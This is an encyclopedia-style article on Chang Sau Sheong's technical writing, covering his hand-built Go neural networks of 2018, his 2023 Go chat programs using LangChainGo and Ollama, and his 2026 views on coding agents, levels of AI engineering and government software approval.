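# Chang Sau Sheong's technical writing on building applications with large language models

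## The author and his programming blog before language models

Chang Sau Sheong is a Singaporean programmer who writes books and blog posts for other programmers. He is also Chief Technology Officer and a Deputy Chief Executive of the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which leads the digital work of Singapore's government, according to GovTech Singapore's *Our team* as of October 2026. On his personal blog he typically builds a small working version of something familiar, such as an arcade game or a chat service. Since 2023 some of these programs have used large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Chang was already teaching machine learning on the blog in 2018, with programs short enough to read in one sitting.

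### Books and jobs

Chang has written five programming books, according to *Mr Chang Sau Sheong*, a speaker biography from the Singapore International Cyber Week conference. The first three are about Ruby, a language that many web developers use. The fourth, *Go Web Programming*, is about building web applications in the language Go and came out in July 2016. Manning's author page, *Sau Sheong Chang*, lists Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian editions. The fifth is *Go Cookbook*. Chang has also run GopherCon Singapore, a conference for Go programmers, since 2017, according to LoveReading's *Sau Sheong Chang*.

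Chang does not think of his technical writing as teaching. In Go Time's *Books that teach Go*, a podcast interview from about five years after the Manning book, he recalled that his father, a physics teacher, had told him never to become a teacher. He had wanted to be a writer, and came to see software as another way to make something out of nothing. His first book earned him almost no money and the second burnt him out. Then O'Reilly, which had turned down all his early proposals, asked him to write a third. He said he writes "for my future self", to keep a record of what he once understood. He learns a language by copying code from wherever he can find it, running it, and taking it apart. His blog posts read like records of this process, and they include disappointing results.

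Chang has spent most of his career in companies. In *My Tech Adventures in the Public Sector*, Chang (2024) described joining the National Computer Board, a forerunner of GovTech, in the late 1990s and leaving after a couple of years to found a startup. He later worked at PayPal, Yahoo and HP, and then spent more than six years at SP Group, Singapore's power utility, where he ran its digital business, SP Digital. He wrote his 2018 machine-learning posts during that time. He then joined the investment company Temasek as an operating partner and worked on its AI strategy team. He stayed eight months before GovTech hired him, according to iTnews Asia's *GovTech gets new Deputy Chief Executive*.

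It is not certain which job Chang held when his first posts on LLM chat programs appeared in August 2023. He wrote on 25 September 2024 that he had been at GovTech for more than a year, so he started there no later than September 2023. He was most likely already there in August, but he may still have been in his last few weeks at Temasek. He has continued to program while in senior roles, and in January 2024 he worked on three projects at once in a single hackathon.

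### Go, and the models it calls

Go is a general-purpose programming language that Google engineers released in 2009. Its compiler translates the programmer's code into a file that the computer runs directly, and catches many mistakes in the process, such as using text where the program needs a number. The language has few features, and its standard library includes a web server, so a small web application needs little else. Chang stays with Go as much from habit as for its merits. He told Go Time that he had tried Rust, a newer language, but had nothing in particular he wanted to do with it and went back to Go. He thought he had started with Go in 2015, but his slides, *Developing Web Applications with Go* (Chang, 2014), are dated 19 August 2014.

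An LLM is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building an answer one token at a time. Training is the search for parameter values that make the predictions good. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. A long conversation or document may not fit, and then the programmer has to decide what to leave out.

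Hardly any application programmers train such a model. A company such as OpenAI keeps its model on its own machines and offers an API, an interface through which other programs send requests and receive replies, so the programmer never handles the model's parameters. The code can be very short. LangChainGo's *Building applications with LLMs through composability, with Go!*, the introductory page of an open-source library that gives Go programs a common way to call different models, has a complete example of about twenty lines. The program connects to OpenAI, requests a good name for a maker of colourful socks, and prints the reply, "Socktastic". The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with a big enough computer can download the model and run it without sending any text to an outside company.

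Parameters and training, the two ideas under all of this, are what Chang had worked through by hand in the spring of 2018.

### A neural network by hand

On 24 March 2018 Chang published *How to build a simple artificial neural network with Go* on his old blog, sausheong. He begins with what ordinary programs do well, which is to follow exact instructions, and with a task for which nobody can write the instructions down: telling whether an animal is a bird. People pick that up from examples and corrections. His first model of the process is a single multiplication,

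o = i × c

where i is the input, o the output and c a parameter that the program may change. One correct pair is known: an input of 10 should give 26. Chang guesses c = 2 and gets 20, which is 6 too low. He tries 3 and gets 30, which is 4 too high. With 2.5 the output is 25, and with 2.6 it is exactly right. The finished predictor turns a new input of 20 into 52. He compares the procedure to a number-guessing game, and everything after it in the post is a way of guessing less blindly when there are many parameters.

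An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a separate parameter, called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. Chang uses the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. He points out that without a nonlinear function like this, a network amounts to linear regression, however many neurons it has. He arranges the neurons in three layers, with the input layer feeding a hidden layer, which feeds the output layer. The weights between two layers form a matrix, so one matrix multiplication computes the weighted sums for a whole layer.

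Training needs a rule for changing each weight. Chang takes half the squared difference between the target t and the output o as the error, and asks how that error changes when one weight changes. The chain rule of calculus splits the question into factors: the error changes with the output at the rate −(t − o), the output changes with the neuron's sum at the rate o(1 − o), and the sum changes with the weight at the rate h, the signal arriving from the hidden neuron. Multiplying them gives the slope. The program steps down the slope, and a learning rate l keeps the step small:

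new weight = old weight + l × (t − o) × o(1 − o) × h

As an illustration with numbers that are not Chang's, suppose the hidden neuron sends 0.6, the weight is 0.5, the target is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The sum is 0.3, which the sigmoid turns into 0.574, so the error is 0.326. The correction is 0.1 × 0.326 × 0.245 × 0.6, or about 0.0048. The new weight of 0.5048 raises the output only from 0.574 to 0.575, and training consists of an enormous number of such small corrections.

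The hidden layer is harder to train because its target outputs are unknown. Chang distributes each output error among the hidden neurons in proportion to their connecting weights, then drops the denominators to simplify the calculation. In the illustration, the hidden neuron would receive 0.5 × 0.326, or 0.163. The exact derivation multiplies each output error by o(1 − o) before passing it back. Chang's code omits that factor, so its updates to the hidden weights only approximate gradient descent, though well enough for this task.

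The network identifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images that are each 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, one per pixel, 200 hidden neurons (a number Chang calls arbitrary) and ten outputs, one per digit, for a total of 158,800 weights. Chang trained it with five passes through the 60,000 training images, which took eight minutes. It then classified 97.72% of 10,000 test images correctly.

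The program has a mistake that he does not mention. Each line of the data file contains the correct digit followed by 784 pixels, but the code reads the first 784 columns as inputs. The network therefore receives the answer in both training and testing, and the last pixel is left out. This probably made almost no difference to the score, because the digit is at most 0.045 after scaling, while a fully bright pixel is 1. Strictly speaking, though, the score is not a clean test result. Starting the inputs one column later would fix the mistake.

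### The same network from libraries

Chang returned to the digits on 1 May with *Building simple artificial neural networks with TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and MXNet/Gluon*. He used these neural network libraries from Python because Go offered little in this field. He opens by conceding that people who only want to solve a problem don't normally write a network from scratch. He then builds nearly the same three-layer network with each library and trains it for fifty passes over the data.

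| Version | Accuracy Chang gives |
|---|---|
| Go, by hand (March) | 97.72% |
| TensorFlow | 97.25% |
| Keras | 99.42% |
| PyTorch, Adam optimiser | 95.17% |
| PyTorch, SGD optimiser | 98.29% |
| MXNet with Gluon | 97.49% |

An optimiser is the rule that turns slopes into changes of weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is close to the March rule, while Adam adjusts the step size for each weight during training. Chang switched to Adam in TensorFlow because plain gradient descent took so long to settle, but in PyTorch Adam did worse.

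Chang's code computes the Keras figure, the best in the table, as one minus the average squared difference between outputs and targets, so it isn't the share of digits the network read correctly. A confidently misread digit has an average squared difference of only about 0.2, because eight of its ten outputs are still right. An overall average of 0.0058 would then mean something like 3% of digits wrong, which puts Keras level with the others.

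Chang was struck by how similar the libraries were. With each one, the programmer loads the data, defines a model, trains it and uses it to make predictions. This reminded him of the web frameworks he had used for twenty years, which also differ more in style than in substance. He says he did not intend the comparison as a contest.

The two posts are in a good order for teaching. A reader who has written the March program can recognise TensorFlow's matrix multiplication as the step between layers, and knows what loop runs inside the single Keras command that trains a network. The Keras mistake also supports this order. The command that evaluates the network returns a single unlabelled number, and only someone who remembers how the error was defined will notice that it measures something else.

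### Counting words

Chang dropped neural networks in *Sentiment analysis with a simple naive Bayes classifier in Go* (29 May 2018). He had been reading Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, which sorts machine learning into five schools, and its chapter on the Bayesians reminded him of a Ruby program he had blogged about almost ten years earlier. He rewrote the program in Go to classify reviews as positive or negative.

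The method uses Bayes' theorem, under which the probability of a category given a document is proportional to the probability of the document given the category, times the share of all documents that fall in the category. Chang calculates the document's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words. The method is called naive because this treats the words as independent of one another, which they are not. Before counting, the program strips punctuation, removes very common words such as "the", and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "cat" and "cats" count together.

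In Chang's example, "good" makes up 10 of the 100 words in the positive reviews, a probability of 0.1. His code adds one to every count, which raises this to 0.11. Without this step, a single word missing from the training reviews would make the whole product of probabilities zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that "battery" occurs twice among the positive words, and that 100 negative words include "good" once and "battery" four times. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, "good battery" scores 0.11 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.00165 as positive and 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005 as negative. The positive score is 3.3 times the negative one, so Chang's program classifies the review as positive. It requires a ratio above 1.1 and otherwise answers "unknown".

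He trained the classifier on labelled sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp, a thousand from each, holding back about a tenth for testing. He was pleased with the results but careful about them, because the people who compiled the data had chosen clearly positive or clearly negative sentences, and real reviews are messier.

### Where the blog went

Chang's old blog, sausheong, ends in December 2019 with a guide to using a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, as a programming machine for an iPad. At the top of that post, he added a note that he had moved to Medium, a commercial blogging platform. Links in Ecosyste.ms' *LangChain for Go* show that his posts had their own domain by August 2023, although the addresses still have Medium's format. Two of those links lead to the posts in which he turned to LLMs, *Creating a simple ChatGPT clone with Go* and *Creating a ChatGPT Clone that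 Runs on Your Laptop with Go*.

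## Chat programs in Go and answers drawn from documents

LangChainGo's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists the posts on Chang's two ChatGPT clones among its articles on using the library. Both programs therefore presumably used LangChainGo to reach their models. Chang's repository *Monsoon* matches the second program, which runs on a laptop. The steps described here are common to such programs, and Chang's code may differ in the details.

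### From the browser to the model and back

A user types a question into the program's web page, such as "What is the monsoon?", which appears in one of the screenshots for Chang's *Monsoon*. JavaScript on the page sends the text to the Go server as an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser uses to fetch a page. The server then runs the function that the programmer has assigned to the request's address. *Creating your own ChatGPT*, by the programmer rexposadas, builds a comparable program around a function named `handleChat`.

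This function adds the user's text to a list of messages and sends the whole list to OpenAI in a second HTTP request. Each message has a label identifying its writer as the user, the model, or the programmer, whose general instructions usually come first. The request also names the model and includes an API key, a long password that OpenAI issues to the programmer. Linux Magazine's *Let an AI chatbot do the work* explains that a program with a key can use the model without the login page a person has to go through.

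The main reason to put a Go server between the browser and OpenAI is to keep the OpenAI key out of the browser. JavaScript on the page could call OpenAI directly, but then any visitor could find the key in the page's code and use it to make requests, and OpenAI charges the key's owner for each one.

OpenAI can return the reply when it is complete or stream it, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Streaming lets the user start reading almost at once, though the last word arrives no sooner. The Go server passes the text on to the page and adds the finished reply to its list of messages. Go handles each request in a separate goroutine, a lightweight thread, so one user's ten-second wait does not hold up other users.

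A small demonstration can keep a single list of messages on the server if the programmer is the only user. If two people use the program at the same time, they will see the model answer each other's questions. A public site therefore needs one list per visitor, and usually recognises the visitor by a cookie.

### Why the program sends old messages again

After the first answer, the user might ask "When does it reach Mumbai?" The model can only work out what "it" means if the request also contains the earlier question and answer, because its parameters do not change during a conversation and it keeps nothing from the first request. Craig Dunn (2023), writing about OpenAI's API on a Microsoft blog in the same month as Chang's posts, gave this lack of memory and the limit on request size as the two reasons why long chats need special handling.

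If each question has 50 tokens and each reply has 150, the first request contains 50 tokens, the second 250 and the third 450. After twenty exchanges, the user has typed 1,000 tokens, but the program has sent 39,000. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of exchanges, and OpenAI charges for every token it receives.

The standard version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time, had a context window of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold both the request and the reply. Twenty exchanges come to 4,000 tokens, so a twenty-first would exceed the limit. Dunn's remedy is a sliding window, in which the program sends only the most recent messages. The chat can then go on indefinitely, but the model's replies can't draw on the earlier ones. Another option is to have the model summarise the old messages and send the summary in their place, which requires an extra request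 and loses detail.

### What LangChainGo adds

Calling OpenAI directly from Go is not difficult. The programmer defines Go types that match OpenAI's message format, converts the list of messages to text, attaches the API key, sends the request, checks for errors and decodes the answer. This takes a few dozen lines of code, which LangChainGo reduces to a handful.

The library is more useful when a programmer wants to change models, because each company's API has its own format for messages, errors and streaming. In LangChainGo's own example, the program connects to OpenAI by calling `openai.New()`. In *Using Ollama with LangChainGo*, a tutorial from November 2023, it instead calls `ollama.New(ollama.WithModel("llama2"))` to connect to a model on the programmer's own computer. The code that sends a prompt and receives the reply can stay the same. A copy of the library's documentation on pkg.go.dev,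 Go's package site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral among the providers a program can switch between.

A common interface works best for features that all the models share, and a feature that only one company offers may arrive late or not at all. LangChainGo was also only six months old when Chang wrote his posts; its repository dates from 18 February 2023. For a program that will only ever use one hosted model, calling the model directly is hardly more work and leaves one less thing to break. But Chang was about to replace the hosted model with a local one, so the library was a sensible choice.

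### The same program on a laptop

Running a chat model on a laptop had only just become practical. In March 2023, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that he had run a GPT-3-class model on his own laptop for the first time. He ran Meta's LLaMA with llama.cpp, Georgi Gerganov's C and C++ program, and compared the moment to the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that developers could take apart and modify.

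Ollama made this much easier. It downloads open-weight models, runs them and offers them to other programs through an API. Ecosyste.ms dates Ollama's repository to 26 June 2023. Willison (2023) reports in *Ollama* that by 18 July the software had an installer for newer Macs and could already run Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. Users could download the model from Ollama's registry without opening an account or joining a waiting list.

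*Monsoon* is probably the program from Chang's second post, or a later version of it. Its README describes a simple ChatGPT clone in Go that uses Llama-compatible models through Ollama. It is less clear whether the program already used Ollama when Chang published the post, though the dates are consistent with that. The README also links to TheBloke's Llama-2-7B files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. TheBloke was an account that specialised in ready-quantized copies. Someone using Ollama's registry would not have needed these files, so the link could be left over from a first version that ran them with llama.cpp or something similar. But Ollama can also load files from elsewhere, so the program may have used it from the start.

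With Ollama, the browser still sends the question to the Go server, which still sends an HTTP request with the list of messages. The request now goes to another program on the same machine, so it needs no API key or internet connection. The server still has to resend the old messages each time, and Llama 2's context window was also 4,096 tokens.

The programmer has to make some choices that OpenAI makes for its customers. Llama 2 came in a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which Meta had trained further to answer people. The base version may well follow "What is the monsoon?" with a list of other geography questions. The programmer also has to choose a model size that the laptop can hold.

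### Seven billion parameters in a laptop's memory

The "7B" in Llama-2-7B stands for 7 billion parameters. Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, and 16 bits are 2 bytes, so the model needs

7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB

of memory before it has processed a single word. Many laptops in 2023 had 8 or 16 GB in total, and the operating system and browser need some of that. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model needs only 3.5 GB.

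Four bits can represent only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, but the parameters are fractions. Quantization programs therefore divide the parameters into small blocks and store one scale factor for each block. For example, if a block contains 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and 0.04 and the scale is 0.1, the program stores the whole numbers 1, −3, 7 and 0. When the model runs, it multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. The larger values change only slightly, while the smallest becomes zero. A model can still work with many small errors like these, but its answers become somewhat less accurate, especially with fewer bits.

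The scale factors also take up space. One common format stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 parameters, which adds half a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 3.9 GB. Willison similarly found, in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, that the first LLaMA 7B came to 4 GB after 4-bit quantization. The conversation takes up memory too, because the program stores intermediate results for every token in the context window. For Llama-2-7B at 16 bits, these come to about half a megabyte per token, or about 2 GB when the window is full. A laptop with 8 GB of memory can therefore just about run the model, with little else open.

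Quantization also makes the model faster, for a reason that surprised many programmers that summer. To produce one token, the computer has to read all the parameters from memory once, and with a single user it spends most of its time waiting for them. Willison (2023) quoted a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy between the M2 chip in a MacBook and the A100, a chip for data centres. The A100 can do about 200 times as much arithmetic, but it reads memory only about 20 times as fast, at 1,935 GB per second against 100. In a one-person chat, the laptop is therefore only about 20 times slower. Dividing 100 GB per second by the size of the model gives the most tokens per second that an M2 could produce:

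| Bits per parameter | Size of a 7-billion-parameter model | Upper limit on an M2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 GB | 7 tokens per second |
| 8 | 7 GB | 14 tokens per second |
| 4 | 3.5 GB | 29 tokens per second |

Real speeds are lower, but at 4 bits the text can still appear faster than most people read. At 16 bits, waiting for a long answer becomes tedious.

### Hosted or local

Saving money is a weaker reason to run the model on a laptop than it seems. In August 2023 OpenAI charged $1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo. The conversation of twenty exchanges, with 39,000 tokens in and 3,000 out, would have cost about six and a half cents. Running it on a laptop uses a little electricity. Recovering an extra $1,000 spent on a laptop would take more than fifteen thousand such conversations. For somebody who already owns the laptop, though, experiments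 are practically free, and a mistake in a loop can't run up API charges.

Privacy is the better reason to run a model locally. Notebookcheck's *Your own ChatGPT, offline* points out that a cloud service sends everything the user types to the provider's servers. With LM Studio or Ollama it stays on the device, and the program works without an internet connection. This matters for medical notes, unpublished work or an employer's documents. In a LangChainGo program, though, switching between a cloud service and a local model can take a single line of code, and the web page looks the same either way, so a user who relies on the privacy of a local model has to know which one the program uses.

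In 2023 the local version gave clearly worse answers than the hosted one. Tom's Hardware's *No Cloud Required* tested Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA-based model of the same size as the ones Chang used, and judged it "not nearly as good as GPT3.5 or GPT4" but decent for its size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was newer but still small. This hardly matters for learning how a chat program works, because the program handles mediocre and good answers the same way. A programmer who wanted an assistant for daily work would have chosen the hosted model, unless the text had to stay on the machine.

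### What has aged since 2023

The models have aged most. In June 2024 Ollama's description listed Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. By August 2026, as CodeTriage's *ollama* shows, it listed Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2, MiniMax, DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Qwen and Gemma, but no longer Llama. Some of these are far too big for a laptop, but in November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on one. The memory calculation still works, and gives about 13.5 GB for 27 billion parameters at 4 bits, nearly as much as Llama-2-7B needed without quantization. A reader with a program like *Monsoon* may only have to change the model's name to get much better answers.

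LangChainGo is still in use. Awesome Go's *langchaingo* records an update on 11 November 2026, 9,784 stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like) and 434 open issues. Some of the library's defaults have become outdated. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / tmc/langchaingo issues and pull requests* lists a mid-2025 question from a user, Akihiro Suda, about whether the library would stop using gpt-3.5-turbo as its default OpenAI model. A programmer who copies an old example should therefore name the model explicitly.

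Programmers also have more libraries to choose from. *Run OpenAI, Claude, Mistral, llamafile, and more from one interface* introduces Mozilla.ai's any-llm-go, which also offers one way to call hosted and local models. The Go project has not settled on a single library, and the Go Blog presents several versions of the same question-answering server, built with different packages, so that readers can compare them. It also explains why the overall structure of a program like Chang's has lasted better than its parts. An application that uses an LLM is much like any other networked application. It needs to exchange requests with other machines and handle many of them at once, and Go was good at both long before ChatGPT.

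### Answers drawn from documents

The server in the Go Blog's example uses a collection of documents to answer questions. A model can draw only on its training and the text of the request. In an example from *Retrieval Augmented Generation in Go*, ChatGPT, whose information about Go stopped at version 1.20, invented a plausible purpose for GOTOOLCHAIN, a setting introduced in Go 1.21. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. GovTech Singapore's course notes, *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, describe RAG as probably the most popular and practical use of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. No RAG program by Chang is known.

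Ardan Labs' *RAG in Go* (2026), for example, uses LangChainGo to search the Go Vulnerability Database, a public collection of security flaws in Go packages. The program has an embedding model turn each document into a list of numbers, which it stores in a database. TutorialEdge's *Building RAG Applications in Go* explains that programs split long documents into chunks before this step, because a whole document may not fit in the context window. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into numbers in the same way and looks for the most similar stored lists.

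A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "Can a ZIP file crash my server?" becomes (0.8, 0.6). A report on a crash in an archive reader is (0.6, 0.8), a report on slow image decoding is (0, 1), and a report on weak passwords is (−0.6, 0.8). All these lists have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the archive report, 0.6 for the image report and 0 for the password report. The program would put the archive report into the request, even though it may share hardly any words with the question, and perhaps add the image report after it.

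The search always returns the nearest passages, even when none of them contains the answer. A question about a package with no known flaws will bring up reports on other packages, and the model may wrongly apply them to the package in the question. RAG programs therefore usually instruct the model to answer only from the passages and to indicate when they don't help. The programmer still has to test whether the model follows these instructions.

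## Coding assistants and the changing work of programmers

Chang wrote the code for the August 2023 chat programs, and the model generated the replies. A coding assistant uses an LLM to suggest, write or change code. The simplest ones complete the line a programmer is typing. Coding agents carry out several steps on their own, and their internal structure resembles that of a chat program. The agent sends the model the list of messages and descriptions of tools, such as those for reading a file, editing a file or running the tests. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the whole list again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

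Chang has no known post in which he gives a coding assistant a series of tasks and records how it did. The closest work is a code repository listed in Good First Issue's *sausheong repositories*, an index of his GitHub projects. In it he builds the same agent three times, with kits from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He last changed the repository on 2 June 2026. He took the same approach in a May 2018 post, where he built one neural network with several libraries.

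Chang sets out his views on coding assistants in a long Medium post, *From vibe coding to agentic engineering*, and in a talk he gave to GovTech's suppliers in May 2026. The post is undated, but it presents the same ideas as the talk. Both are a different kind of evidence from his programming posts. A reader of the 2018 posts can run the code, check the score and even find the mistake in it. In the talk, Chang was speaking as a senior official, telling companies where his agency was heading. The post appeared on his personal account, but it is mostly about GovTech's strategy and draws largely on his conversations with colleagues and people in the industry.

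### From Copilot to Claude Code

Chang was cautious about coding assistants at first. Computer Weekly's *How enterprises can ride the AI coding wave* covers a talk he gave at the Stack developer conference, probably in 2024. He questioned the common claim that AI makes work 50% faster, asking what kind of work people meant and whether a chief executive could then take back half of the budget. GovTech had run a four-month pilot of GitHub Copilot and GitLab with 70 people and measured an average productivity gain of 24%. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024) similarly reports that coding tasks were 21–28% faster with Copilot. It also warns against relying on the tool without a grounding in programming.

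Those figures are out of date because the tools have changed. In the Medium post, Chang writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to dominate industry discussions. Some GovTech engineers had stopped writing code by hand and were using Claude Code with the Agent Prime Directives, GovTech's shared collection of security rules, platform documentation and reusable prompts. The collection saves each team from writing out the same conventions for the model.

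Chang also describes using Claude Code on a codebase he had not touched for months. The agent found the right files faster than he could have, made the changes and ran the tests. Chang, who learns by taking code apart, realised afterwards that he had approved the result with "no real understanding of what had changed or why it worked". If it had broken a week later, he would have had to start from scratch. He doesn't identify the program or the change, so nobody can repeat what he did.

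Chang calls it "folly" to trust an LLM's answer fully, but wise to use LLMs to work towards an answer. To maintain engineers' understanding, he suggests having them write the specification before the agent writes the code, scheduling regular hands-on programming, and treating code review as a way to learn. He doesn't report having tested any of these suggestions.

### Five levels of AI engineering

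The talk and the post both use a scale of five levels, which Chang credits to Dan Shapiro. One fault can illustrate all five. Suppose a chat site keeps a single list of messages on its server, so visitors see one another's conversations. (The example is not Chang's.)

At level 1, the AI suggests code completions. The programmer finds the fault, opens the right file and starts typing a function that looks up each visitor's own list. The tool then suggests the rest of the function. Chang places early GitHub Copilot at this level and repeats the level's nickname, "spicy autocomplete".

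Level 2 covers tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, which carry out tasks across several files. The programmer describes a fault, and the agent finds the relevant code, changes the server and the web page, and runs the tests. The programmer then decides whether to keep the result. Chang calls this level "AI coding assistants", although these tools are already agents.

At level 3, an agent takes a ticket (an entry in the project's to-do list) and carries it through to the live site. A visitor's complaint could become a working fix without a programmer directing the steps. People define what the software should do and review what the agent produces. Chang calls this supervisory engineering and thought very few organisations had reached it.

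Level 4 divides the work among specialised agents. One might design the new way of storing conversations, another write it, a third test it and a fourth put it online, while people coordinate them. When Chang wrote the post, he considered this largely theoretical but close to happening.

Level 5, which Chang considered the theoretical endpoint, is the "software factory". The organisation asks for a private chat service, and agents produce the whole system. No person needs to know that it contains lists of messages.

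At each higher level, people hand over a larger piece of work and see less of how it is done. Chang would therefore let low-risk, easily rebuilt software move up to level 3 or 4, but keep the country's most critical systems at level 2, under tighter controls. He has seen organisations apply level 1 rules to level 3 tools, and writes that it "doesn't end well". According to GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* (2026), he told the suppliers that most Singapore agencies were experimenting at level 2.

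### Three claims to the suppliers

Chang gave the talk "How AI is shifting the build calculus" on 19 May 2026 at Industry Engagement, an annual event where GovTech tells technology companies what it plans to buy. He made three claims, which he argues more fully in the Medium post.

Chang thinks decision speed now limits projects more than engineering capacity does. For decades, managers asked for features faster than engineers could build them. He thinks agents are reversing this, and that the capacity to decide what to build, check it and cope with the results will be scarce. In his example, a team builds and tests a prototype in two weeks, but the security review then takes three weeks, approval to buy hosting takes a month, and the data review takes another two weeks. The last approval comes from a committee that meets once a quarter.

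If these steps follow one another and the average wait for the committee is half a quarter, approval takes about 15 or 16 weeks. Suppose building used to take 26 weeks. The whole project then took about 42 weeks and now takes about 18, so it is only a little over twice as fast, even though building is 13 times as fast. Halving the building time again would save just one week, while having the committee meet monthly would save more than four. The arithmetic holds for any project with these delays, but Chang gives no figures from real projects to show how common they are. He offers the example as a pattern he sees emerging.

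Chang suggests keeping the approvals but adding pre-approved environments where applications that meet set criteria can go live without individual review. He also suggests a fast track for low-risk software and letting teams make more decisions themselves, with audits afterwards.

The second claim is that specifications may outlast code. If an agent can rebuild a program whenever someone needs it, the description of what it should do, and the record of why people chose it, may be worth more than the program. Chang admits that this "sits uneasily" with him. Governments run systems for decades and have to explain how they work, and he asks what an auditor would examine if the code were disposable. He also gives the opposing argument that AI can write a specification from code as easily as it can write code from a specification, and that code is unambiguous, while specifications drift and leave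 things out.

A specification can leave out details that affect a program's results. Suppose it requires a 9% tax on a purchase of three items at $0.95 each. A program that rounds the tax on each item charges 27 cents, while one that rounds once at the end charges 26. Both follow the specification, so an agent that rebuilds the system from it could change people's bills. Someone could add the rounding rule, but only after noticing that it mattered, and an old system may contain thousands of such choices. For this reason, GovTech's work on old systems starts from the code. Its tool Graphiqode analyses existing programs to map their dependencies and extract their business rules. Chang concludes that specifications may suit software that teams rebuild often, that code may remain the better record for long-lived systems, and that many organisations will need both.

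The third claim is that teams will shrink. Chang expects one person with AI to build and try out a prototype before any engineers join, so that a failed idea takes up days instead of months. He suggests that three people might deliver what used to take fifteen, but gives no example. His evidence is a few stories. He told the suppliers about a data scientist on his team who had built an application with no product manager or developer. In the post, he describes a product manager who built a useful internal tool over a weekend. The tool used real data and solved a problem that colleagues had waited months for engineers to address, but it had no security review, tests or maintenance plan, and nobody else knew it existed. The story shows that one person can produce a prototype, but not how many people are needed to make it safe and keep it running.

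At the event, Chang put less weight on team size than the claim suggests. GovInsider quotes him as saying that people's roles matter, not how many people there are. He also plans to keep hiring junior engineers, who have fewer habits to unlearn, and worries more about senior ones. He once persuaded a C programmer to try Java, but the man kept writing C in Java's syntax, got none of the benefits and concluded that Java was no good. Chang sees engineers making the same mistake when they use an agent only to look up syntax.

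In the post, Chang argues that a supplier's offer of twenty engineers is worth less if five government engineers with AI can do the same work, and that agencies may need to pay for results instead of effort. Many suppliers sell that effort, so the talk was partly a notice to its audience about future contracts. Listeners had good reason to take it seriously even if the forecast about team sizes turned out to be wrong.

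### Classifying the code

At the same event, Chang said that agencies, which already classify their data by sensitivity, must now classify their code as well: "We cannot do this without proper code classification."

A coding agent that uses a hosted model sends every file it reads outside the agency's systems, and it may also have permission to change files or run commands. The agency therefore has to know which code may leave its systems and what an agent may do with that code. If all code had the same classification as the data it processes, the program behind a health service would be as restricted as the patients' records, even if it contained none of them. Chang argues that code is typically less sensitive than data, and that separating the two lets programmers use AI tools safely on much more code.

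A program that detects tax fraud might reveal which claims escape inspection even if it contains no taxpayer's name. Somebody has to judge each case, which is presumably why GovTech uses several tiers and keeps a record for auditors. The risk also depends on the tool, even when the program is the same. In the post, Chang contrasts Claude Code, using a model in Singapore and read-only access to files, with Copilot, using a model overseas and broad access. GovTech's teams already classify code, but Chang writes that the policy for code owned by other agencies still needs clarifying.

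### Two studies of the bottleneck

GovTech's figures are weak evidence for the claim about decision speed. Chang reports that heavy users of Copilot submitted twice as many merge requests as light users, but the heavy users may have been more productive to begin with. A merge request, which GitHub calls a pull request, is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is added to the main program. Chang warns in the same post that counting merged requests measures activity, not value. Two studies from 2026 test the claim better.

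In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and AI came to write about 90% of all pull requests. The changes in review were just as large:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| All pull requests | 3.1 times the early-2025 level |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1.5 times |
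| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times |
| Share with at least one human review | from 89% to 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | from about 19% to 84% |

This supports the part of Chang's claim about checking. The amount of code grew faster than the number of reviewers, and the company kept up by letting more requests skip human review rather than by reviewing faster. AI-written requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and merging. But if the figures in the table cover the same months, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many requests as before, because the total grew enough to outweigh the drop in the share they reviewed from 89% to 68%.

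The company's solution did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed about the same, and the share that they later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues rightly call these measures coarse, since developers won't reverse a change because of a security hole that nobody has noticed. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, because developers told to double their output have a reason to split one change into two.

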